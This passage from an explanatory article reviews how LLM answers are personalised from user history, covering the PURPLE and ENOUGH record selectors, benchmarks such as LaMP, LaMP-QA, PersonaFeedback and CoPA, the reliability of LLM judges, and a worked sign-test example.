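PURPLE always supplies five records, even if Tom asks only how many kilometres are in 26 miles. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes ENOUGH, which can supply anything from zero to ten. Like PURPLE, ENOUGH starts with 20 candidates from Contriever. At each step, a small trained network called the controller scores every remaining record and the option to stop, then takes whichever scores highest. The answering model runs only once, after the controller has stopped.

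Three quantities determine what the controller learns. The first is the gain over an empty selection, meaning a prompt with no records in it. For a selection S and a reference answer y of |y| tokens, let

ℓ(S) = log p(y | S, x) / |y|

This is the average log-probability per token of the reference answer. The gain is then

g(S) = ℓ(S) − ℓ(∅)

and it is negative when the records do more harm than good.

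Gain alone can't show that a selection is personal, as the random emails in LaMP demonstrated. ENOUGH therefore adds a **matched-replacement test**, which swaps one of the user's records for a similar record from somebody else. The replacement matches the original in task, subject, length and relevance to the question, and in date where there is one. What the other user did, such as the tag they chose, plays no part in the matching. For a record d in the selection, the test compares

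own gain = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without d)

replacement gain = ℓ(S with d replaced) − ℓ(S without d)

The specificity of a record d is its gain minus the average gain of three replacements, with any negative gain counted as zero. The specificity of the whole selection is the average over its records, and it counts only if the selection does better than an empty one.

Suppose the task is to predict how Maya will tag a science-fiction film. The correct tag has an average log-probability of −1.50 with no records, −1.20 with two of her past tags, and −1.40 if one of those two is removed. The gain from the selection is therefore 0.30, and the removed record contributes 0.20. Three other users' tags for similar films, put in its place one at a time, contribute 0.08, 0.04 and −0.02. The negative value counts as zero, so their average is 0.04 and the record's specificity is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. Most of the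 record's value is specific to Maya, and other users' tags for similar films would, on average, have provided the rest.

The third quantity, token cost, is the number of tokens the selection adds to the prompt, divided by a fixed reference budget. After rescaling gain and specificity so that no task dominates, ENOUGH aims to maximise

gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.10 × cost

Calculating gain and specificity requires the reference answer, which isn't available when a user asks a new question. So before deployment, software calculates the values of many selections on training examples, and the controller learns to predict these values from the question and the records alone. Because some records are only useful alongside others, the controller scores each record by the best selection that could follow from adding it. It stops when it predicts that no further record would improve the selection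 enough to justify including it.

### Results on LaMP

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on the six LaMP tasks with public data, using each user's earlier records to predict later behaviour. These results use Qwen3.5-9B as the answering model. Lower scores are better on the product-rating task.

| Task | BM25 | Contriever | PURPLE | ENOUGH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (% correct) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
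| Film tags (% correct) | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.1 | 53.9 |
| Product ratings (average error in stars) | 0.317 | 0.314 | 0.290 | 0.269 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.455 | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.493 | 0.488 | 0.519 | 0.530 |

ENOUGH performed best on every task, and did so again when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B. It added an average of 510 tokens to the prompt, compared with PURPLE's 905, and answered slightly faster. Its lead over plain retrieval is about four percentage points on citations and film tags but only about 0.01 on headlines. PURPLE did worse than both plain methods on paper titles, so learned selection doesn't always improve results.

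Annotators also compared ENOUGH with PURPLE on 200 headlines and 200 tweets, without knowing which method had produced each version. They preferred ENOUGH's version 58.7% of the time, and more than half of the remaining judgements were ties.

The matched-replacement test suggests that a good part of what retrieval adds on LaMP comes from showing the model a relevant worked example, whoever wrote it. The average gain was 0.041 per token with the user's own records and 0.024, nearly 60% as much, with matched records from other users. Some of that 0.024 may still be personal, because the test as Liu and colleagues define it changes one record and leaves the user's others in place. Swapping the whole selection for another user's cut the gain to 0.005, but those records weren't matched to the question, so the drop reflects a loss of relevance as well as of personal information.

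### How many records are enough?

Liu and colleagues also used Contriever with a fixed number of records. The table's quality index combines all six tasks, and the last column shows the share of outputs that were worse than the model's output with no records.

| Records | Quality index | Tokens added | Worse than no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.6 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.5 | 560 | 18.6% |
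| 5 | 98.7 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.9 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

Average quality peaks at five records and then falls. The last column matters more for anyone deploying such a system. Even at the best fixed length, nearly a quarter of the outputs were worse than with no history. The average doesn't show this because the improvements outweigh the damage. ENOUGH reduced the share of worse outputs to 15%.

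ENOUGH mostly stopped at a sensible point. When Liu and colleagues forced it to add one more record, the addition was worthwhile 18.0% of the time and made the output worse 16.9% of the time. After three extra records, those figures were 9.9% and 35.9%. ENOUGH also handles the problem in Tom's example well. In a test where the candidates included one useful record, adding a near-duplicate of it increased the average selection by only 0.07 records. ENOUGH handled contradictory evidence less well. Adding a record with similar content but different user behaviour raised the share of worsened outputs from about 13% to 19%.

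The option to add nothing matters most for users with little history. ENOUGH used no records for 26.6% of questions from users with short histories and 8.3% of questions from users with long histories, probably because a long history is more likely to contain something that helps.

The *IntPro* experiments also favour deciding case by case. Liu, Wu and colleagues took one trained model and made it retrieve always, never, or only when it chose to:

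| Correct intent (%) | Never | Always | When the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights in articles | 48.7 | 45.4 | 51.5 |
| Lines of dialogue | 67.3 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Social media posts | 75.5 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

Always retrieving was worse than never retrieving on two of the three datasets. In one case, a reader highlighted "cyber kill chain" to get a definition. The search found a record with a nearly identical term, and the model wrongly concluded that the reader wanted the history of the concept. A close match can therefore mislead the model, which is a milder form of the problems that irrelevant memories cause in assistants. The test measured whether the model identified the user's intent, so it doesn't show that the final answers would have been better without retrieval.

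### Reference answers, short texts and the first search

PURPLE and ENOUGH both need reference answers to train on. LaMP has them because its tasks are to reproduce something a user did. In one task, Salemi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase a user's tweet, and the model has to turn the paraphrase back into the original. But there is no record of the answer Tom should have received about running. A developer could use ratings or follow-up questions instead, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is often sparse or noisy, and leave the problem open.

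Training the selector also requires the probability that the answering model assigns to each reference answer, which many closed models don't provide. A developer could train the selector with an open model and use it with a closed one, but neither team tested that. Liu and colleagues trained a new controller for every answering model, and Yuan and colleagues trained PURPLE separately for every task.

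The tasks are very different from ordinary questions. Three of the six that ENOUGH used require only a label or a rating. The other three require a headline, a paper title or a tweet. The target headlines and titles average 10 words, and the tweets average 17. Salemi and colleagues chose short texts partly because they are easier to score. An answer to Tom would take several paragraphs, and different parts of it could draw on information about his knee, his blood pressure and his preference for short answers.

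Retrieval can help with longer writing. *LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark of tasks such as writing abstracts and product reviews, reports that personalising with retrieved records improved ROUGE-1 by 30% on average. It is less clear whether learned selection adds to this. With a small model, Phi-4-Mini, PURPLE beat Contriever by 0.3 to 2.7 points out of 100 on three LongLaMP tasks. With Llama-3-8B, the two were within 0.2 points of each other on all three tasks, and on two of them the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. LaMP-QA, which does test answers to questions, instead trains a planner to work out what the answer should cover.

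Finally, PURPLE and ENOUGH can choose only from the 20 records that the first search returns. If Tom had asked 30 questions about exercise, his one question about a swollen knee might not be among the 20, and neither method could then select it, however useful it would be. The search can miss the indirect evidence in VIBE-BENCH in the same way. When Liu and colleagues widened the pool beyond 20, ENOUGH did slightly worse, perhaps because the controller had more chances to choose badly.

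## How can anyone tell whether an answer suits a particular person?

According to the survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), only the person an answer is meant for can judge accurately whether it suits them. But *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 ACL conference, a leading venue for language research, and found that only two had run studies with real end users. *ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025), which presents a method for scoring long personalised texts, adds that bringing the same people back for every new study is infeasible.

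Researchers often rely on the one answer a person wrote or picked in the past. That answer was good enough, but it doesn't show which other answers would have suited them too. If Tom accepted a reply about swimming, he might have been just as happy with one about cycling, but the cycling reply will score lower on a test that treats the swimming reply as the only right answer.

### Comparing an answer with a reference text

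The cheapest method is a word-overlap score such as ROUGE-1. Its usual formula is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, rather than counting the words they share. Suppose the reply Tom accepted was "Ask your surgeon before you run."

| New answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
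| Don't jog until your doctor has cleared the knee. | 2 × 1 / (9 + 6) = 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Run before you ask your surgeon. | 2 × 6 / (6 + 6) = 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first answer gives nearly the same advice as the reference but shares only the word "your" with it. The second gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score even though it could injure Tom. Such extreme cases are rare because real answers are longer, but the score still depends on wording, so it suits evaluating imitation better than evaluating question answering.

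ExPerT also needs a reference text, but it compares points instead of words. A language model splits the answer and the reference into points, called aspects, each with the passage that supports it. It matches aspects across the two texts, then compares the matched passages on content and writing style. Precision is the share of the answer's aspects that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's aspects that the answer covers. If an answer has five aspects, the reference has four, and three match fully, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.75. The F-score combines them as 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

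The method is explainable in the sense that a developer can read the list of matches to see why an answer scored as it did. Its agreement with human judgements was 0.74, compared with 0.50 for ROUGE-L. But an answer gets no credit for good advice that the reference leaves out. In the example, two of the five aspects count against the answer, even if Tom would have welcomed both.

### Choosing between fixed answers: PersonaFeedback

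A test can avoid scoring free text by offering fixed options. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a model a user profile, a question and two answers, and ask which answer suits the user better, so guessing would be right half the time.

The benchmark has 8,298 of these choices, covering 200 invented people whose profiles were based on 20 real ones. For each question, the researchers generated one answer from the relevant parts of the profile, one with 80% of the profile hidden and one with no profile. Nine annotators acted as the user and picked the most helpful and best-fitting answer. The easy tier pairs the chosen answer with one that is more generic or doesn't fit the person. For the other tiers, models rewrote the answers into close variants, and the annotators compared those. Pairs with strong agreement became the medium tier, pairs with moderate agreement became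 the hard tier, and the researchers dropped the rest.

GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy, 80.0%. On questions written for a particular persona, it chose correctly 90.6% of the time in the easy tier, 76.5% in the medium tier and 69.1% in the hard tier. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did no better, and o3-mini scored 79.9%. Larger models were more accurate. For example, Qwen2.5 scored 71.4% with 7 billion parameters and 77.6% with 32 billion.

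Length may explain some of the success in the easy tier. Tao and colleagues had a separate model score the answers for verbosity. It rated the preferred answer as wordier in 84% of easy persona-specific pairs, but in only 61% of hard ones. A model could therefore do well on the easy pairs by favouring longer answers and ignoring the profile.

The researchers also compared three ways of informing the model about the user. Giving it the profile worked best, while retrieving items from the persona's history worked about as well as giving it nothing. In one case, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat after skiing, and the search returned notes on a fat-loss diet but nothing about the user's home region. Missing such details is a weakness of retrieval, but the experiment's design also favours profiles. The annotators chose the right answers by reading the profile, so a model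 given the profile has the same text they used, while a model given retrieved items has to reconstruct it.

Picking the better of two answers is also easier than writing a good one. A model might pick the answer that mentions Tom's need for medical clearance, yet leave this out when writing its own.

### Scoring against a rubric: CoPA

A rubric lists what an answer should do, and an LLM judge scores each item. Tom's rubric might include whether he is cleared to run, what he can do until then, and how exercise will affect his blood pressure. If each item is scored out of 2, an answer that gets 2, 1 and 0 scores 3/6, or 0.5. Salemi and Zamani score answers this way in LaMP-QA. Unlike word overlap, a rubric allows many different good answers, but its scores depend on how well the items are chosen. A simple average also weights every item equally, so missing the knee lowers the score no more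 than missing the blood pressure.

In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for rubric items that would apply to anyone. They used Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the asker accepts one. Sometimes the asker accepts a less popular answer. In one example, the community preferred a conceptual explanation with a diagram, while the asker accepted a solution in code. Both answers are usually good in such cases, so the choice may reveal something about the asker.

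Starting from 6.8 million questions, Su and colleagues filtered the data down to 15,963 users who had each made at least three such choices. They gave a language model the question, the answers and up to 50 of the user's recent questions, and had it explain why the user preferred the accepted answer. Three models then grouped the explanations repeatedly, and the researchers kept the six factors that came up most consistently:

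- **Cognitive trust:** the answer meets the user's standards for credible information.
- **Situational anchoring:** it fits the user's immediate circumstances.
- **Schema consistency:** it builds on what the user already knows.
- **Cognitive load management:** it is as complex as the user can comfortably handle.
- **Metacognitive scaffolding:** it helps the user think the problem through.
- **Affective and motivational resonance:** it fits the user's mood and motivation.

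Two experts checked 500 of the explanations and accepted 97%, but, as with *PersonaFactor*, nobody asked the users. The prompt also shaped the result by giving the model the role of an educationalist and requiring an educational or psychological theory for every reason, which left little room for simple practical reasons, such as that the code worked.

The finished benchmark covers 1,985 users. A model reads each user's 50 most recent interactions and describes what that person wants on each factor. An LLM judge then scores an answer 0, 1 or 2 on each factor, and the total is rescaled to between 0 and 1.

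| Information given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | 0.582 |
| Most recent questions | 0.583 | 0.619 |
| Retrieved questions | 0.591 | 0.620 |
| Profile | 0.621 | 0.661 |

For comparison, answers that users had accepted averaged 0.783 and the top-voted answers 0.592. Using profiles gave the best scores with both models, though the score again measures how well an answer fits a profile written by a model.

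To test the scoring, the researchers checked whether it ranked the accepted answer above the top-voted one. It did so in 51% to 55% of cases, depending on the subject area, and tied in 18% to 26%. An LLM judge without the factors succeeded in only 10% to 19% of cases, because it tied in at least 75%. Excluding ties, scoring with the factors was right about 68% to 70% of the time and the plain judge 63% to 75%. The factors therefore help mainly by separating answers that a plain judge scores equally, and scoring with them is still wrong in nearly a third of cases without a tie.

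Some of those errors may come from the data. Nearly 73% of the accepted answers appeared no earlier than the top-voted ones, so askers weren't simply taking the first reply. But later answers have less time to collect votes, so timing may explain some of the apparent differences in taste.

### How well can other people judge for the user?

A study can have people rate an answer on a scale or choose the better of two, instead of using a rubric. Tom might give a running plan 80 out of 100, or prefer it to a cycling plan. Choosing is often easier, and it avoids the problem that two people who like an answer equally may score it differently. Both methods record how much someone liked an answer, which may differ from how much they understood or gained from it.

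When the user isn't available, researchers often ask outsiders to judge from a description. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested this with survey respondents whose real choices they knew. Crowd workers read a description of a respondent and guessed which of two options that person had picked. The majority vote of three workers was right in 63.3% of 300 cases, and GPT-4 was right in 62.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Descriptions often lack the relevant detail. Dong and colleagues point out, for example, that it's hard to predict what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. GPT-4 was right in 79% of the 48 cases where it reported high certainty, so asking a judge how certain it is can help researchers set aside cases where the description doesn't give enough information.

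Long answers are harder to judge on someone else's behalf. In a small study in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions from another person's viewpoint. On personalised prompts, they agreed with each other only about 40% of the time, and several said they had skimmed the longest answers.

### Can a language model be the judge?

LLM judges can score thousands of answers cheaply, but they tend to overrate personalisation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five models answer questions with and without relevant facts from real users' conversations. Three annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Every LLM judge gave higher ratings than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. However,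 the annotators were also judging on other people's behalf, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.325, so the judge's low correlation partly reflects how hard the task is.

Several LLM judges also favoured answers that mentioned the user's details outright, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators' ratings barely changed. Of the five models, those that wrote such phrases most often also favoured them most as judges, which is a good reason not to let a model judge its own answers. The order of the answers can also sway LLM judges. A common precaution is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a tie if the verdict changes.

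*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 403 scenarios, each with one correct answer and one containing a deliberate error. In one scenario, a user first insists on online-only options and later prefers a hybrid arrangement, but the faulty answer still follows the old requirement. On a shared sample, people recognised 94.4% of the errors in which an answer neglected information it should have used, while the best reported judge recognised 63.9%. Judges often noticed a problem but misclassified it as the opposite error, using information that didn't apply. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation barely helped.

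How often a judge wrongly flags correct answers also matters. Kimi K2.5 caught 66.5% of the errors but flagged 24.6% of the correct answers. A judge that labelled every answer as over-personalised would have caught 67.7% of the errors, but it would also have flagged every correct answer.

Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers who were trying out a tool that writes personalised research reports, then had four LLM judges predict which outputs each researcher had liked. The test set had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always guessing "liked" would be right two times in three. No judge did significantly better than that. The interviews also revealed nine common faults that the team's automatic scores had missed, such as profiles that overstated a person's expertise. All these judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better but would need the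 same check against real users.

### What should a personalised answer be compared with?

Even with a reliable judge, a result can have several explanations. Each comparison below rules out a different one.

| Compare answers using the user's profile with answers using | Explanation this can rule out |
|---|---|
| No profile | The model would have answered just as well anyway |
| A mismatched profile | Anyone's details, or simply more text, would have helped as much |
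| The full history | The profile leaves out information that would have helped |
| Retrieved records with the same number of tokens | One method won because it supplied more text |

Extra text can raise a score without being personal, as the random emails in LaMP showed, so a test needs a mismatched profile for comparison. In one set of *LongLaMP* results on writing abstracts, ROUGE-1 was 0.369 without personalisation, 0.382 with a random, non-personalised control and 0.383 with records retrieved for the user. Without the control, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of personalisation. In another set, the scores were 0.387, 0.382 and 0.416 in the same order, so the user's records did raise the score there.

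The mismatched profile should come from someone who resembles the user, much as ENOUGH's replacement records resemble the originals. Tom's profile would easily outperform Maya's even if it was no better than no profile, so a fairer control would be the profile of another man in his fifties who wants to start exercising. Swapped profiles can also test a metric, as Salemi, Killingback and Zamani did with ExPerT, because a personalisation score should fall when the profile belongs to someone else.

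Equal token budgets apply only to the prompt, and PRISM-X showed that the length of the answers needs attention too. Researchers can ask for answers of similar length or adjust for length afterwards.

In all of these comparisons, the history should stop before the question. Otherwise it might include Tom's message thanking someone for suggesting a bicycle. As a control in the CoPA experiments, Su and colleagues scored answers on randomly generated factors. On engineering questions, the random factors identified the accepted answer 25.6% of the time when the profile came from an earlier question, and 46.2% when it came from the question being tested. With the six real factors, the same change raised the figure only from 51.6% to 55.1%. Building the profile from the question being tested can therefore make a poor method look almost as good as a better one.

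### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a developer collects 200 questions from 200 people and has the same model answer each one with and without the asker's profile. The askers see both answers in random order, without labels. They prefer the personalised answer 88 times and the generic one 62 times, and have no preference 50 times.

A sign test asks how surprising this would be if the profile made no difference. It leaves out the ties, which favour neither side, and treats the other 150 questions as coin tosses. On average, 150 tosses give 75 heads, with a standard deviation of √150 / 2, or about 6.1. The personalised answers won 13 more than that. The probability of a gap at least this large in either direction is

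p = 2 × P(W ≥ 88) ≈ 0.04

where W is the number of heads in 150 tosses. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the developer can report a statistically significant preference for the personalised answers. It does not mean that there is a 96% chance that the profile helps.

The result is also fragile. If one person had chosen the generic answer instead of the personalised one, making the split 87 to 63, p would be about 0.06. The personalised answers won 58.7% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 66%, so the true advantage could be tiny or substantial. With ties included, 44% of the 200 people preferred the personalised answer, 25% had no preference and 31% preferred the generic one. A developer might reasonably hesitate to switch on a feature that gives nearly a third of people an answer they like less.

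The coin-toss calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If 20 people had asked ten questions each, a few enthusiasts could account for most of the wins, and the developer would need to analyse the results by person. Trying several methods and reporting the best one also makes a lucky result more likely. Balepur and colleagues guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five methods, the threshold would be 0.01, and the result here would not be significant.

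Beating the generic answer also doesn't show that the profile worked because it belonged to the right person. Suppose the developer repeats the test against answers based on other people's profiles and gets 80 wins, 72 losses and 48 ties. The p-value is about 0.57, which is no good evidence that the user's own details mattered. The details may still have helped, because a test this size can easily miss a small effect. If people preferred the answer based on their own profile in 55% of comparisons that weren't ties, the developer would need about 780 such comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

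## Does a profile improve answers over no profile?

Salemi and Zamani ran a similar but larger comparison. For LaMP-QA, they had three models answer 2,830 test questions with no information about the asker, with the asker's history and with a random user's history. An LLM judge scored the answers. Adding the asker's history clearly helped one model and made little difference to the other two. The gains were larger when they also trained a model to predict what askers want, but it is unclear how much of the extra gain comes from personalisation. Their paper calls the history a profile, although it is a set of retrieved records, not a written description.

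### How LaMP-QA takes a rubric from the asker's own words

A Stack Exchange post has a title, usually a question of about 12 words, and a description of around 160 words that explains what the asker needs. In LaMP-QA, the model has to answer the title without seeing the description, which supplies the grading rubric. The user history consists of the asker's earlier posts with their descriptions. Askers in the test set have more than 100 earlier posts on average, though the number varies widely.

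Salemi and Zamani started from an existing collection of posts and had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove questions that have the same answer for everyone or whose descriptions had too little detail to produce a rubric. The remaining questions fall under arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. For each question, Gemini listed the points the asker wanted an answer to address, with the asker's words as evidence. These points are the rubric aspects, and test questions have about five each. Annotators compared the aspects for 100 questions with the descriptions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average.

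In one published example, a parent asks about introducing English to a toddler later than planned. The hidden description explains that the family lives in India and already speaks two other languages, that the pandemic has closed the daycare where the boy was going to learn English, and that the parent speaks some English with him at the park. Gemini extracted seven aspects from this. The judge gives each aspect 0 if the answer doesn't cover it, 1 if it covers it somewhat and 2 if it covers it very well. A sensible but generic answer might score as follows (the scores are invented):

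| Rubric aspect | Score |
|---|---|
| The family already speaks two languages | 1 |
| Daycare closed, so the boy has heard little English | 0 |
| He may feel left out at playschool | 1 |
| The parent already speaks English with him at the park | 0 |
| Effective ways to introduce English | 2 |
| Whether 21 months is too old for a third language | 2 |
| English is the common language in their city | 0 |

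The answer's score is the total divided by the maximum:

score = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / (2 × 7) = 6/14 = 0.43

Unlike in PersonaFeedback and CoPA, the rubric comes from the new description and the history comes from older posts, so a model can't do well just by repeating its input.

However, the score measures only coverage. It doesn't penalise irrelevant advice, and the judge isn't asked to check facts. Many people would also tell an assistant more than the title. If this parent had typed the whole description into a chat, the model would have known about the two languages without any history.

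### How well the judge agrees with people

Salemi and Zamani compared three ways of using an LLM judge, each given the asker's description. In the pairwise method, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters picked the better of two answers. Its verdict changed in 78% of cases when they reversed the order of the answers. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict only half the time, so the position of an answer must have mattered more than its content.

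They checked the other two methods against human choices on 100 questions. Annotators read the description and two answers, then chose the one that better met the asker's needs. Scoring by aspect favoured the same answer as the annotators in 73% of cases. Direct scoring, where the judge gives the whole answer one mark between 0 and 1, did so in 58%. With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. The annotators weren't the askers, but they had the askers' own account of what they wanted, which gave them far more information than the short descriptions Dong and colleagues gave their crowd workers.

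Scores also depend on the size of the judge. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 gave answers an average score of 0.94, compared with 0.44 from the 32-billion version. The smaller judge agreed with the annotators only 48% of the time. LaMP-QA scores from different judges therefore can't be compared directly.

### Three models under four conditions

In the simplest personalised condition, Contriever retrieves the user's ten earlier posts that are most similar to the question. The answering model receives these posts with an instruction to learn the user's preferences from them. Another condition does the same with a random user's posts.

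The last condition adds a planner, a separate model that reads the question and the asker's ten posts and lists the aspects the asker probably cares about. The answering model also receives this list. If Tom asked how to start running, the planner might list "medical clearance", "low-impact exercise" and "blood pressure". Salemi and Zamani fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as the planner, using the rubrics of the 24,333 training questions, but didn't train the answering models.

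These are the average test scores in the first version of the paper, from May 2025:

| Information given to the model | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3270 | 0.4160 | 0.4681 |
| A random user's history | 0.2811 | 0.3471 | 0.3743 |
| The asker's history | 0.3998 | 0.4281 | 0.4708 |
| The asker's history and a plan | 0.4566 | 0.4525 | 0.5338 |

The asker's history alone raised GPT-4o-mini's average score by 0.0027. With about five aspects per question, that equals one aspect moving up one level, such as from 0 to 1, on about one question in 40. On lifestyle questions, however, the history lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.5112 to 0.4884 and Qwen 2.5's from 0.4582 to 0.4481.

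A random user's history made every model worse than no history. Salemi and Zamani take this as confirmation that the histories are specific to their users. But GPT-4o-mini scored 0.0965 higher with the asker's history than with a random one, and 0.0938 of that gap came from the random history lowering the score below that with no history. The prompt instructed the model to learn the user's preferences from the posts, which would encourage it to apply a stranger's interests to the question. The random users also weren't matched to the askers, so many of their posts were probably about unrelated topics.

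### What the 39% and 62% gains compare

Salemi and Zamani report in the abstract of the published version (November 2025) that personal context improves performance by up to 39%. In their first version, they also report a gain of up to 62% over a mismatched profile. Both figures match Gemma 2's result with the planner, where its score of 0.4566 is 39.6% above 0.3270 and 62.4% above 0.2811.

Each figure therefore compares a system that includes a trained planner with a system that had no training for the task, so the percentages combine the gain from training with the gain from the history. They are also the results for the model that improved most. With the planner, the gain over no personalisation is 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Qwen 2.5. Adding only the asker's history improves results by 22% for Gemma 2, 3% for Qwen 2.5 and less than 1% for GPT-4o-mini.

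### Later tests of plain retrieval

Two groups have since repeated the comparison between no history and retrieved history, using the same 32-billion-parameter judge. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context in Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) retrieved three posts per search. In *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retrieved ten.

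| Model | Posts | No history | Retrieved history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.3362 | 0.3588 | +0.0226 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.3782 | 0.3928 | +0.0146 |
| Gemma3-4B | 3 | 0.3750 | 0.3695 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma2-9B | 10 | 0.3496 | 0.4051 | +0.0555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0.4220 | 0.4277 | +0.0057 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.4426 | 0.4500 | +0.0074 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.5006 | 0.5180 | +0.0174 |

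Gemma 2 again gained much more than the others, so the original result for that model was repeatable but not typical. With ten posts of history, scores on lifestyle questions fell again for all three Qwen models in Qiu and colleagues' test, including a drop from 0.5872 to 0.5346 for Qwen3-4B. With three posts, lifestyle scores rose slightly on every model. This may be because ten old posts include more material that doesn't apply to the asker's present circumstances, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

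Retrieval did better in the *PersonaFactor* experiments, raising the LaMP-QA scores of all four models that Su and colleagues tested. The two larger models gained most, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest model in any of these tests, so stronger models may be better at using a history. The prompts and other details of the set-up probably matter too, because Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters gained in these experiments but lost slightly in the table above. Retrieval also raised scores on CoPA.

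The evidence suggests that adding retrieved posts to a prompt improves answers on average, but the effect could range from a slight loss to a large gain. Running the same comparison on several of the leading models of late 2026 would be useful.

### Is the planner's gain about the individual?

The planner's advantage has held up better. Qiu and colleagues found that it beat plain retrieval on all four of their models, by between 0.036 and 0.096. But this gain may not come from personalisation. A planner could work out from Tom's old questions that he has a bad knee, but it could also improve his answers by learning from thousands of rubrics what people asking about exercise generally want to know.

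A second published example shows how much a planner could predict without knowing the asker. In the title of their question, a student asks how narrowly or broadly to look for undergraduate research. The rubric has four aspects: balancing breadth and depth, cold-emailing professors, deciding whether to broaden the search before emailing, and suitability for an undergraduate. The title contains the first and last of these, and emailing professors is standard advice. The personal detail in the description, the student's interest in mathematical logic, forms part of one aspect.

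Salemi and Zamani tested the planner method with zero to ten of the asker's posts, in steps of two. Scores rose with the number of posts, so the history does contribute. With zero posts, the planner still has the question and what it learned in training about what askers mention. The rise from zero posts to ten is therefore a fairer measure of personalisation than the 39%, which also includes the benefit of training.

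Training without any history can produce similar gains. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to write down what the asker might want before answering. Their method, IAP, rewards answers that cover the hidden rubric aspects and doesn't supply the asker's earlier posts. It raised the scores of six models by between 0.033 and 0.081. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.4160 to 0.4565, while the planner with ten posts raised the same baseline score to 0.4525.

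Taken at face value, this means the planner's whole gain on that model could have come from learning what askers generally want. However, it is unclear whether the model saw only the question. The published prompt contains nothing else, but the formal definition of IAP also includes the asker's description, which is the source of the rubric. If the model did see the description, the comparison with the planner would be invalid.

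Qiu and colleagues trained the answering model itself, with a method called GRASP. Two copies of the model receive the question and the asker's history. The teacher copy also gets the rubric, and the student copy writes an answer. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student therefore learns to write as if it had the rubric, and doesn't need one at test time. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.5357 this way, compared with 0.4640 for the planner and 0.4277 for plain retrieval.

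As a control, they gave the teacher rubrics that belonged to other questions. All four models then scored no higher than with plain retrieval, so the rubric's content matters and extra training alone doesn't produce the gain. But this control changes the question's subject along with the person. A teacher that sees the toddler rubric while answering a question about research posts gives bad guidance whoever is asking. To isolate the effect of matching the rubric to the person, they would need to swap rubrics between two people who asked nearly the same question.

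The best evidence that a trained system uses individual details comes from PR², the method in Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani's paper. The model writes its own queries to search the user's history and can search again after reading the results, rather than searching once with the question. In one case, a user asked how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish. The model searched for the user's field and institution, found old posts about jobs for mathematics graduates, and based its answer on mathematics. It couldn't have learned the field from the question or from general knowledge of what postdocs want.

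PR² raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 0.5256, from 0.3928 with plain retrieval. During training, the method compares each answer with one written without the history, so the model learns to search only when doing so helps. Removing this comparison lowered the score to 0.4736, a much larger change than any gain from plain retrieval on that model. A simpler method, also trained to search the history, scored 0.4674. PR² learned from the same kind of rubrics as IAP, so part of its gain over plain retrieval is probably a general improvement too.

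The missing experiment is to train one planner on questions alone and another on questions and histories, then test the second with the asker's posts and with posts by a similar person. LaMP-QA tests a random history only with plain retrieval, not with the planner.

### Which parts of a history help?

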